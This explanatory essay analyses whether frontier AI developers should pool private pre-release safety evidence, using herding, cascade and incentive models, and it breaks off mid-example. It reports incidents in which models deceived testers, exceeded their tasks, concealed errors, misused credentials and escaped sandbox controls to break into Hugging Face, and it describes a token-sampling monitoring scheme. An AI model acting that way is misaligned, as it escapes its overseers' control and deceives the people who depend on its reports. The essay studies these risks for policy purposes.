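# Pooling AI Developers' Private Safety Evidence Before Release

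## What developers know before release and what pooling would change

Before releasing a model, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models test it for dangers such as the ability to break into computer systems or give useful help with biological weapons, and a tendency to deceive the people supervising it. They publish some of what they find, but keep private other test results, incidents during training, and their staff's judgements about how risky the model is. Under pooling, an organisation would collect this private evidence from several developers, combine it, and return a result that all of them could use.

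On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that The Wall Street Journal had broken the story earlier that day. Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond its assigned task without checking back for directions. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes expectations that the model would be much better at working without human help, so its faults were closely related to its selling point.

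Competitors learn that a developer has decided not to release a model, and why, only if the developer announces it or someone leaks it. OpenAI might well have eventually announced this decision, since it had disclosed other trouble over the summer. But a rival that notices only that a launch hasn't happened cannot tell whether the model was dangerous or disappointing, or whether the developer was short of computing power. The reasons Jain gave are specific, but to use the finding, another developer would also need to know how often the model deceived its testers, in which tests, and whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier the same month, also deceived them, but less often.

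Releases are therefore a skewed sample of what developers have concluded. Suppose four companies examine models of about equal capability, and two release while two quietly hold back. A fifth company sees two releases and no warnings. If it takes the releases as reassurance and sets aside a worrying result of its own, it has moved toward a cascade, in which each company copies earlier decisions and no longer acts on its own private evidence of danger.

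### Kinds of private evidence

Capability tests measure the most a model can do in a dangerous field. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's staff run automated tests on every model the document covers, and may add slower studies with outside experts. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best tools available, because this comes closer to what a determined attacker might extract. For major launches, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of testing, the evaluations in each field it tracks and its reasons for deploying, but reserves the right to redact or summarise them. This material usually appears in a system card, the safety report that a developer issues with a new model. Rivals can run their own tests on the released product, but its safeguards make it more restricted than the version OpenAI's staff tested.

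Outsiders also find it difficult to judge how hard the testers tried. In the public history of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its evaluations in the policy's first year omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Staff had noted the gap in an internal report, and the company thought it unlikely to have mattered much, but a competitor who saw only the scores would have had no reason to discount them. Outsiders have similar trouble assessing a developer's judgement. When Anthropic decided in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of a threshold for automating AI research, it added that ruling out that level of ability now took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It then published what it called the external-facing version of a report on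 the risk of sabotage by the model, and presumably kept a fuller version internal.

Behavioural tests check whether a model tends to lie about its work, exceed its instructions or hide a mistake when it could do otherwise. GPT-6.1 Astra failed on these grounds. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, OpenAI publishes details of its risk assessments when a model launches. Because a shelved model never launches, the models with the worst results are the least likely to get a system card, and competitors read mostly about models that passed.

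Safeguards are the filters, monitors and access rules around a model, and safeguard tests measure how well they hold up under attack. For models that need safeguards, OpenAI's staff compile an internal report on each route to severe harm, the measured effect of the defences, and the remaining risk. The company promises to publish information about safeguards only for models beyond its "High" capability threshold, and it allows redactions. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a precise account of a hole in a filter could help attackers exploit it. Rivals can try to trick a released model into misbehaving, but they cannot see how many attempts the developer's monitors catch afterwards. The amount of extra computing that safeguards need does sometimes become public. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring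 samples every token (a fragment of text), aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and requires roughly 20% extra computing.

The incident behind that monitoring happened well before any release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how, during internal cybersecurity tests, models running with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Constantin reported that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026).

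Incidents are harder to keep quiet when they have an outside victim. On 16 September, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported six more incidents, along with a new process for reporting such events inside the company. The models concealed errors, misused credentials and moved files online, among other things, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*. These models were unreleased and in training or evaluation, so competitors could not have learned of the incidents by watching OpenAI's products. Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, are even more hidden. Many will fall below any threshold for a formal report, according to *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry-funded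 non-profit through which leading developers exchange safety information.

Developers disclose some information that their releases alone would not show. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed on 18 August 2026, before the launch, that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, includes a section on disclosing incidents. This weakens the case for pooling somewhat, since competitors can read the announcements. But a count of six incidents doesn't show how many training runs they came from or how likely the developer was to detect them. A developer with better monitoring will also find more to disclose, and may look worse than one that monitors little and publishes nothing.

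### Rivals' releases in developers' own rules

A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out what safeguards different capabilities would require. OpenAI and Anthropic both take competitors into account in theirs, but in different ways.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. In doing so, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create, using "any public evidence" of how those companies protect them. Separately, if OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that a competitor has released a model of High or Critical capability with weaker protection, it may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's and share evidence that they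 are.

The clause dates from April 2025, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. The company was still using the framework's thresholds on 1 September, when it placed Astra at the Critical level in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI's newer document for regulators has no equivalent clause. It ties deployment to whether the remaining risk is acceptable, although it lists "insights from other deployed models" among the inputs to the company's risk assessments.

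Anthropic has changed its rules more openly. Its first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, the company has separated the measures it plans to take whatever others do from a stricter set that it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen. It has also adopted commitments that depend on competitors, meant to keep it in line with the stricter set when it "can be confident" that other relevant developers are doing the same.

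The size of this change is debatable. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary by someone at Anthropic, says that earlier versions of the policy already allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both made part of their conduct depend on knowing what competitors do, and both require a degree of certainty that public information will rarely provide. Pooled evidence might provide it, but that could improve safety or weaken it. It might give Anthropic the assurance it needs to hold to the stricter measures, or equally give OpenAI the confirmation it needs to loosen some of its own.

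### Collecting, combining and returning

A pooling body collects private evidence from several developers and combines it into a finding that no contributor could have reached alone. It then returns the finding to the contributors early enough for them to act on it.

Collecting developers' safety evidence doesn't inform their competitors unless the results are shared. If a government institute tests five developers' models and sends each company a report only on its own model, the institute has all five results, but each company still has only its own. This may make the institute better able to warn a minister or object to a launch, which has some value, but the next developer deciding whether to release a model still has to guess what its competitors found from what they released.

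Developers' safety evidence is hard to combine. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and a score from a model that never refuses is not comparable to a score from a model with safeguards. Shared formats would help. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues for structured safety documents before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues, and its early guidelines include how to investigate incidents of misbehaviour. If several developers wrote such documents to one outline, a pooling body could compare them line by line. This would probably help most with rare events, because strange episodes that look isolated at each of five companies may reveal a pattern with a common cause when compared.

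Returning findings quickly can conflict with keeping their source secret. In September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, followed it with two more models, and dropped a fourth planned for October. A yearly digest would have come too late for most of those decisions. But if only a handful of companies contribute and the pooling body returns a finding within days, others may guess whose model it concerns, even if the company isn't named.

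Three existing channels could do some of what pooling would do. Government institutes, such as CAISI in the US Commerce Department and the UK's AI Security Institute, test some models before release under agreements with developers. Incident reporting schemes require or invite companies to notify an authority after a defined type of harmful or dangerous event. Industry exchange runs mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum stresses that incident reports generally go one way, from company to authority, whereas exchange is meant to benefit everyone who contributes.

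None of these channels requires anyone to agree to a delay. A developer that receives a pooled finding can still decide alone whether to delay a release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's October 2026 policy paper also treats sharing evidence and agreeing to a delay separately. It lists stronger public institutions for testing models before deployment under one aim, and collective action among developers to pace their work under another. OpenAI also says it will build voluntary standards with other developers, with or without government support.

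### Common and model-specific hazards

How much one developer can learn from another's evidence depends on the hazard. A common hazard is one shared by all models of a given kind or capability. Astra's cyber ability is a fair example. OpenAI concluded that the model, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A company with a similarly capable model has reason to expect the same of it, whatever its own tests have found so far.

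A model-specific hazard is found in only one developer's model or safeguards. One example is the missing monitor in the Hugging Face incident, which was a gap in OpenAI's arrangements at the time. It is weak evidence about whether other developers had left a monitor off, and at most gives them a reason to check.

Often nobody can tell at first whether a hazard is specific to one model or common to many. The deception in GPT-6.1 Astra may have come from a quirk of its training run, or it may result from pushing models to work longer without supervision, in which case every developer doing so should expect it. OpenAI's tests alone cannot settle this, because they cover only OpenAI's models. Results from comparable tests at three or four other companies might. If the hazard is common, pooling provides more observations of it. If it is model-specific, a developer that treats competitors' results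 as evidence about its own model could trust a flawed model because others did well, or hold back a sound one because others did badly.

Pooling evidence would be worthwhile if it led to better release decisions than developers make now by inferring from rivals' releases, and if its drawbacks were tolerable. Both releasing a hazardous model and holding back a safe one count as mistakes. The drawbacks could include leaked trade secrets and security holes, legal exposure, slower launches, and staff writing down fewer findings because they expect outsiders to read them.

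## Models of learning from rivals' releases compared with pooled evidence

Since the early 1990s, economists have modelled what happens when people can see each other's choices but not the reasons for them. Developers who watch their rivals' releases are in much the same position, so these models can help to roughly estimate how much pooling evidence would add.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, describes a hundred people who arrive one after another at two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone initially thinks A has a 51% chance of being the better one, and each person has also received a private tip of equal quality. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A arrives first and chooses A. The second person infers that the first had a tip for A, which cancels her own tip for B, so she relies on the initial 51% and also chooses A. Because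 she would have chosen A whatever her tip, the third person learns nothing from her choice and reasons exactly as she did. All hundred eat at A, although their combined tips make it practically certain that B is better.

Each person in the story makes the best choice she can and has no desire to conform. But when she follows the crowd, her choice doesn't reveal her tip to the people who choose after her. Banerjee calls this harm to others the herd externality.

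### Five developers in sequence

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presents a similar model. It has only two choices, adopt or reject, which makes it easy to apply to releases.

Suppose five developers have each built a system with the same new capability. Either all five systems are hazardous or all five are safe, and the two possibilities are equally likely at the start. Each developer's testing yields a signal, "danger" or "safe", which is right 70% of the time (an illustrative figure), and the signals err independently. The developers decide in a fixed order whether to release, and each sees all the earlier decisions. They consider a wrong release and a wrong hold equally bad, so they release whenever a hazard is less likely than not. If the evidence is balanced, a developer follows its own signal,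 which is also Banerjee's rule for ties.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, is simplest here in terms of odds. A "danger" signal is 0.7/0.3 times as likely from a hazardous system as from a safe one, so it multiplies the odds of a hazard by 7/3. A "safe" signal multiplies them by 3/7. One signal of each kind cancels out, so the combined effect of the signals depends only on how many more there are of one kind than the other.

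The first developer has only its own signal. After a "safe" signal, the probability of a hazard is 0.30, and the developer releases the system. If the system is hazardous, the developer wrongly releases it with probability 0.30.

The second developer can infer the first developer's signal from the first's decision. If its own signal agrees, it makes the same decision. If its own signal disagrees, the odds return to even, and under the tie rule it follows its own signal. Either way it acts on its own signal, so it also errs with probability 0.30, and its decision reveals its signal.

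The third developer's decision may be less informative. If the first two released, the odds of a hazard are 3/7 × 3/7, or 9 to 49, a probability of 0.155. If the third developer's own tests indicate danger, the odds rise only to 9/49 × 7/3 = 3/7, a probability of 30%, so it releases anyway. The fourth developer knows that the third would have released whatever its tests showed, so it learns nothing from that decision and also releases regardless of its own tests. The result is a cascade of releases, and two holds at the start likewise produce a cascade of holds. If the first two developers split, the third is in the same position as the first.

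When the system is hazardous, the first two signals are both wrong with probability 0.09, both right with probability 0.49, and split with probability 0.42. The third developer therefore errs with probability 0.09 + 0.42 × 0.30 = 0.216. The fourth has the same error rate, because after a split it is in the position of the second developer. The fifth errs with probability 0.09 + 0.42 × 0.216, or about 0.181.

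If a pooling body collected all five signals before anyone decided and returned the majority finding, it would be wrong only when at least three signals were wrong, which happens with probability 0.163. The pool would cut the first developer's error rate nearly in half. It would lower the fifth developer's by less than two percentage points, because that developer would already have learned from watching four rivals.

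### The most optimistic developer decides for everyone

If a hazardous system can do serious harm once any company releases it, the most important number is the chance that at least one company does, which error rates for each developer don't measure.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, examined situations where any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. If each member acts on its own estimate of the step's value, the member with the highest estimate decides for all. When each of N members has probability p of wrongly thinking a harmful step worthwhile, the chance that someone takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For five developers who decide alone, each with a 0.30 chance of being wrongly reassured, that chance is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 0.83.

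This is the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. The unilateralist's curse arises in the model even though all the members want the common good and are as likely to guess too low as too high. In a version with graded estimates, where a step has a true value of −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the chance that at least one of four members takes the step is about one half.

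Watching rivals reduces the chance that a hazardous system is released. If each developer sees all earlier choices, that chance is 0.51, because everyone holds back only when the first two developers both receive "danger" signals, which happens with probability 0.49. If all five developers follow the pooled verdict, the chance of release is 0.16. The next table gives these probabilities, along with some that are less favorable to pooling.

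| | Each decides alone | Each sees earlier choices | All follow the pooled verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance that a given developer errs | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Hazardous system: at least one releases | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Hazardous system: all five release | 0.002 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Safe system: nobody releases | 0.002 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

With so few developers, then, pooling helps mainly by preventing the first wrong release. But when the pooled evidence points to the wrong decision, every developer gets it wrong at once. The last row shows a real drawback, because when companies decide separately, at least one is nearly always willing to release a safe and useful system. The model probably overstates this drawback, since it treats a decision to withhold a system as final, whereas a developer can test the system again.

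The improvement in the example doesn't require the companies to agree on anything. All five want the same outcome and see the same five signals, so each would choose the majority verdict. This assumes that developers report truthfully, which rivals may have reasons not to do. Bostrom and colleagues treat sharing data and reasoning as one way of lifting the curse, and deferring to a group decision as another. The second can work without anyone sharing evidence, as in their illustration of a rule that the tallest member decides for everyone. If one arbitrarily chosen developer decided for all five here, the probability that a hazardous system would be released would fall from 0.83 to 0.30, but the other four would have to accept a decision they might disagree with.

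Another remedy needs neither shared evidence nor agreement. A developer with a "safe" signal can consider the case in which its decision matters, which is when nobody else would release. In the example, the other four would then presumably have seen danger, and four "danger" signals against one "safe" make a hazard 93% likely. A developer that reasoned only from this case would never release, so the best response is to demand stronger reassurance than a lone decision maker would. In the graded version of the model, where members would ordinarily act on any estimate above zero, the best threshold is 0.54 for two members and 1 for four. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people could do such calculations, because real decisions rarely reduce to one number.

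One objection is that people who defy the consensus have often been right. A forum essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede the historical record does not clearly favour conformity. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most people with access to them presumably thought it wrong to do so. They reply that successful acts of defiance may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence.

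Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks institutions often contain the problem. For example, a researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch the dangers. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and names future AI as a case of all three. That seems right for releases. The argument for caution is stronger when the release itself is the last check than when later checks would catch a mistake before it did much harm.

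### Pooling before the first decision

The 0.16 depends on collecting all the evidence before anyone releases. Suppose each developer instead discloses its signal only when it makes its decision, so that the second sees one rival's test result, the third sees two, and so on. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of three decades of this research, uses that arrangement as a benchmark. When many developers decide in turn, it works far better than only watching rivals' releases, because evidence keeps accumulating and developers late in the line almost surely decide correctly.

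Letting each developer see all the earlier signals helps very little in a line of five. The error rates are 0.30, 0.30, 0.216, 0.216 and 0.163, and the first four are the same as for developers who only watch their rivals' decisions. The chance that a hazardous system gets out is even slightly higher, at 0.55 instead of 0.51. This is because a watching developer copies two holds in a row whatever its own tests show, whereas one that sees all the signals may still release after two mistaken "safe" readings in a row.

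A pool therefore helps most when several developers have tested comparable systems by the time the first is ready to launch. If one company is many months ahead, the pool at that point holds little beyond the leader's own tests and its rivals' results on weaker models. It can still help the followers, but they gain the least, as the example shows.

In Banerjee's model, a large population can do better if the first few people cannot see anyone else's choice, because they then act on their own information and later people can learn from their choices. A pooling body could apply the same idea by collecting each developer's findings before showing that developer anyone else's. Otherwise, later contributions may partly echo earlier ones.

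Pooling's advantage grows much larger with more evidence. The majority of fifteen pooled independent signals is wrong only about 5% of the time. Fifteen developers who decide in turn, watching each other, do hardly better than five, because the chance of a wrong cascade levels off at 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 0.155. Results are worse in the original model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, where a coin flip breaks ties. The second mover therefore sometimes copies the first against its own signal, and at 70% accuracy the long-run chance of a wrong cascade is about 0.25 by their formula.

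There are fewer than fifteen frontier developers, but five could each contribute three independent tests. The majority result of one developer's three tests would be wrong with probability 0.216, compared with 0.30 for a single test. If all five relied only on their own tests, at least one would still release a hazardous system 70% of the time. If they followed the pooled verdict on all fifteen tests, they would release it 5% of the time.

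### When nobody sees the holds

In the model, watching rivals reduced the chance of a wrong release from 0.83 to 0.51 only because developers could see each other hold back. In reality, a developer's decision to hold back is often invisible or looks like an ordinary delay.

Suppose that developers cannot see when a rival holds back a system, and that each thinks itself equally likely to be anywhere from first to fifth in line. A developer whose tests indicate safety sees that no rival has released. Because rivals may have tested similar systems and held them back, seeing no release is about 1.95 times as likely if the system is hazardous as if it is safe. But the developer's own "safe" signal is 2.33 times as likely if the system is safe as if it is hazardous, which outweighs the lack of releases. The first developer to get a "safe" signal therefore releases, and the chance that a hazardous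 system is released is again 0.83, the same as if developers could not see one another's releases.

The 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes a more general result by Guarino, Harmgart and Huck. When people see only how many others have adopted something, and have no idea of their own place in line, a cascade of rejection cannot start. In a large population a cascade of adoption always does, whether or not adoption is wise. If people have some idea of their place, as in a model by Herrera and Hörner, both kinds of cascade are possible, because someone who knows she came late and sees few adoptions can infer that many people before her declined.

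Developers know roughly who their rivals are and how advanced they are, so the real situation lies somewhere between the two cases. Still, the example suggests that even very limited pooling could be worthwhile. A body could report only that a company had tested a system and held it back for safety reasons, without sharing any test results. This could move developers from the 0.83 case toward the 0.51 case, and it would reveal much less of what companies want to keep secret.

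### Stronger evidence and intermediate choices

Real tests give more than a yes or no, and a sufficiently alarming result can stop a cascade. After two releases, the odds of a hazard are 9 to 49. A third developer would hold back if its own evidence were more than 49/9 (about 5.4) times as likely to come from a hazardous system as from a safe one. An ordinary poor score might not reach that level, but a model's escape from its test environment might well do so.

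*Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 2000) extended the model to allow for evidence of any strength and for people with different preferences. According to the abstract of the 1996 version, wrong herds, in which everyone from some point on makes the same wrong choice, can arise only if there is a limit to how strong a private signal can be. If there is no limit, someone eventually receives a signal strong enough to make them go against the crowd, and people eventually settle on the right action.

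A correct herd may take a very long time to form, and the 2021 survey cites work showing that the expected wait can be infinite. A sequence of five developers is too short for a result about eventual learning to be much use. That result does suggest that a pool should record how strong each finding was, since one dramatic result may deserve more weight than four mild ones, and a simple majority vote would ignore that difference.

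Developers also have options between launching and holding, such as releasing to selected customers, restricting a capability, or delaying by a month. A wider range of choices generally lets rivals infer more about what a developer found, but the survey gives an exception. In its example, private signals are 70% accurate, there is one option halfway between adopting and rejecting, and the loss from a choice grows with the square of its distance from the right one. The first mover picks the middle option whatever its signal, because its expected loss there is 0.25, against 0.30 for following the signal. The others learn nothing from that choice, and they all pick the middle too. With five evenly spaced options, the eventual error is less than half as large. So rivals can learn less from a cautious limited release than from an outright launch or hold, even though the limited release may well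 be sensible for the company making it.

The basic model also assumes that every developer gets its signal for free. If testing costs anything, the second developer in the example has no reason to do it. Its signal would either confirm the first developer's choice or produce a tie, and in a tie, copying is as likely to be right as following the signal. Later developers can foresee this, so they also copy the first, and everyone errs with probability 0.30. Real developers have many other reasons to test, including regulation and hazards specific to their own models. But they are still tempted to rely on a rival's testing, and a pool could increase that temptation if companies could use its findings without contributing any.

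### Different tolerances for risk

So far all five developers have wanted the same thing. Suppose one of them considers a wrong hold three times as bad as a wrong release, perhaps because holding would lose it revenue, while the harm from a release would fall mostly on other people. It will release unless the chance of a hazard exceeds 75%. When three of the five signals indicate danger, a hazard is 70% likely, so this developer releases while the others hold.

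Even with full sharing of evidence, there is then a 0.47 chance that a hazardous system is released. The remaining disagreement does not come from the test results, so more evidence of the same quality would narrow it only by making the answer more obvious. Stopping this developer after a three-to-two finding would take a rule or an agreement in addition to pooling. Pooling still helps, because the same developer acting alone would have released even after a "danger" signal, since one such signal makes a hazard only 70% likely.

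By contrast, a developer that considers a wrong release ten times as bad as a wrong hold will release only if at most one of the five signals indicates danger. It would release a hazardous system 3% of the time but hold back a safe one 47% of the time. A single verdict from a pooling body cannot suit both companies. If the body instead reported the number of "danger" findings, or a probability, each company could apply its own standard, or lawmakers could set one.

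Releases are also harder to interpret when companies differ in how much risk they accept. A launch by a cautious company is more reassuring than one by a company that launches almost everything, and rivals may not know which kind of company they are watching. Smith and Sørensen found that such differences can lead to confounded learning, in which people can no longer learn anything decisive from past choices, and those with the same preferences split between the two options indefinitely. Pooled test results would largely avoid this problem because they don't depend on how much risk the testing company accepts.

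### Tests that fail together

The calculations also assume that the five signals are independent. If several developers use the same benchmark, hire the same outside testers, or overlook the same way of drawing out a model's ability, their tests will tend to be wrong in the same cases.

Under a standard statistical formula, averaging n equally good measurements whose errors have an average correlation of r is as informative as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With r at 0.3, five tests are worth about 2.3 independent tests and fifteen are worth about 2.9. The total could never exceed the equivalent of 1/r independent tests, or about 3.3, however many the pool collected. With r at 0.5, ten tests are worth slightly less than two independent ones, so a pooling body might do better to look for one unfamiliar method than for several more results from a popular one.

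The formula applies to averages of graded scores. For yes-or-no findings, the loss depends on how the tests are linked. In one simple case, there is a 30% chance that a shared flaw gives all the tests the same answer, right or wrong, and a 70% chance that they are independent. The correlation is again 0.3. The pooled error rises from 0.163 to about 0.20 for five signals, and from 0.05 to about 0.125 for fifteen. Adding more signals could not bring the error below 0.09, the chance that a shared flaw makes every test wrong. Correlation also weakens the unilateralist's curse, since there are fewer separate chances for someone to be wrongly reassured. If all five developers decided alone, a hazardous system would be released with probability 0.67 instead of 0.83. Pooling would still help a good deal, though less than under independence.

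The same problem is worse when developers learn by watching releases, because some releases copy others. Suppose all five developers in the original example release in turn. Only the first two decisions reflect anybody's tests, so the chance of a hazard is 15.5%. An observer who counted the five releases as five independent "safe" findings would put it at 1.4%. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect in their survey. In the models they review, people who make it can become highly confident of something false, whereas in the basic cascade model everyone understands how little the crowd's behaviour proves. Experiments can test whether real people reason as carefully as the basic model assumes. A pooling body could at least see which findings came from the same test.

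### Relying on one official verdict

The strongest theoretical worry about pooling is that everyone may rely on a single public finding and stop using what they know themselves. A version of this can happen in the cascade model. Suppose a government institute publishes a finding of its own before any developer decides, and that finding is right 71% of the time, just above each developer's 70%. Every developer whose tests disagree will defer to the institute, so all five decisions rest on one of the six available pieces of evidence and are wrong together with probability 0.29. This is slightly better for the first two developers, whose error rate would otherwise be 0.30, but worse for the other three, who would have had error rates of 0.216, 0.216 and 0.181 by watching their rivals. The announcement still reduces the chance of at least one wrong release from 0.51 to 0.29.

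Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that a noisy public announcement before the first decision can leave some people worse off, but that everyone benefits from public information once a cascade has begun, because people's choices then no longer reveal anything. In the five-developer example, one public "danger" finding as accurate as a single developer's test would be enough to break the cascade after any number of releases, because the next developer would consider its own results again. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' simulation of a thousand people with signals of 75% accuracy, the chance of ending in the correct cascade rose from 0.81 with no public announcements to 0.86 with one on average, and to 0.98 with ten.

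Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, identified a further danger when people want to match each other as well as to be right. Developers plausibly want both, since a company that holds back alone loses ground to its rivals, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have written rivals' conduct into their safety rules. People then use a public finding both as evidence about the hazard and as a guide to what everyone else will do. They therefore give it more weight than its accuracy justifies, and any error in it affects all of them in the same direction. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, likewise found that a motive to match others makes behaviour more sensitive to public information.

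The size of the effect depends on the precision of the public signal, α, the precision of each private signal, β, and the strength of people's wish to match others, m, which runs from 0 to 1. Precision is one divided by the variance of the error. Someone who cared only about being right would give the public signal a weight of α/(α + β), but people in the model give it α/(α + β(1 − m)). If the signals are equally precise and m is one half, the weight is two thirds instead of one half. Making the public signal slightly more precise lowers welfare only if α/β is less than (2m − 1)(1 − m). That expression is at most one eighth, so welfare falls only if private signals are more than eight times as precise as the public one and the wish to match is strong.

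That is a narrow range, and Svensson (2005), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that the model favours transparency except in very special circumstances. Even if public information is only as precise as private information, which he considered a conservative benchmark, people are better off with it than without it. Morris, Shin and Tong, in their reply, called his note an important contribution on how large the effect is in practice. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, found that the original conclusion becomes considerably stronger if the central bank that makes the announcements can also act on the economy directly. For AI, the closest parallel would be an agency that can both block a launch and publish findings about it.

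Svensson's point seems to answer the worry for a pool that actually combines the developers' evidence. The average of five independent signals of equal quality is five times as precise as any one of them, and even if the signals are heavily correlated, their average is at least as precise as one. Both are far above the one-eighth threshold. The worry is stronger for an official verdict based on a few days of testing, if companies with months of their own results treated it as permission to launch.

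How much detail a pool reports can also encourage or discourage this kind of reliance. In the five-developer example, a three-to-two finding of safety leaves a 30% chance that the system is hazardous, while a unanimous one leaves about 1.4%. Developers could not tell these results apart if the body announced only "safe". With the count, they would know that after a three-to-two split, one more independent test could bring the odds back to even if it indicated a hazard.

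## Models of whether competing developers would report truthfully

The calculations above assume that every developer hands over its real test results. But a company competing for customers may do better by hiding or inventing results, and a pooling body often can't tell. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, looks for rules under which self-interested people will bring about a desired outcome. A pool's rules must meet two conditions. Each developer must expect to do at least as well inside the pool as outside it (the participation constraint). Once inside, it must do at least as well by reporting what it found as by reporting anything else (the incentive constraint).

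### Two developers and one bad result

Suppose developers A and B are about to launch similar models. In testing, A has found a hazard that both models share, but B has missed it. If both launch on time, each earns a profit of 6, in arbitrary units. If one launches on time while the other spends three months fixing its model, the one that launches on time earns 10 and the other earns 1. If both delay, each earns 5.

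A company that launches a hazardous model also takes an expected loss of 2 from lawsuits, repairs and lost trust. That loss rises to 6 once the company has a report of the hazard on file, because it can no longer claim it didn't know.

| What A does | What B does | What A earns |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the result and launches | Launches | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Reports the result and delays | Launches, knowing nothing | 1 |
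| Reports the result and delays | Learns of the hazard and delays | 5 |

If the pooling body keeps A's report to itself, only A is delayed. A then earns 4 by hiding and 1 by reporting, so it hides. If the body passes the finding on to B, B would now earn 10 − 6 = 4 by launching alone and 5 by delaying, so B delays without being asked. A then earns 5 by reporting and 4 by hiding, so reporting becomes its better choice.

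This depends on how much a company loses by launching against a recorded warning. If the loss were below 5, B would launch whatever A did. A would foresee that and stay silent, and only a rule or an agreement binding both companies could produce the delay. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) uses a similarly structured model, in which firms advance a technology that could cause a disaster for everyone. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm would prefer to stop if and only if its rivals stop. When the firms can't monitor each other well, the result is a war of attrition.

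A will rarely be sure how B would react. If A thinks B will delay with probability q, reporting is worth 5q + (1 − q), which exceeds 4 only when q is above 75%. If the hazard is specific to A's model, B has nothing to fix, so q is close to zero. Returning findings to rivals therefore gives developers a reason to report common hazards, but no new reason to report flaws specific to their own models. A developer that cannot tell which kind of hazard it has found may well put q below 75%.

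The participation constraint is harder to meet. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the two models share a hazard and one of the companies finds it. In that case the pool raises each company's payoff from 4 to 5, and otherwise changes nothing. Membership is therefore worth 0.1, a sixtieth of the profit from an ordinary launch, and a modest risk of leaked secrets would outweigh it. This calculation leaves out the public harm that the pool prevents, except for the part that would lead to lawsuits against the companies. Without a subsidy or legal pressure, the pool might still have trouble attracting companies, even if all of them would report honestly once they joined.

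### False alarms

The same rule can also give a developer a reason to report a hazard it has not found. Suppose A is running three months late and has found no hazard in its tests. If A says so, B launches and A earns 1. If A falsely reports a common hazard and B holds back for three months to investigate, they launch together and A earns 5. B then earns 5 instead of 10, and customers wait three months for a safe product.

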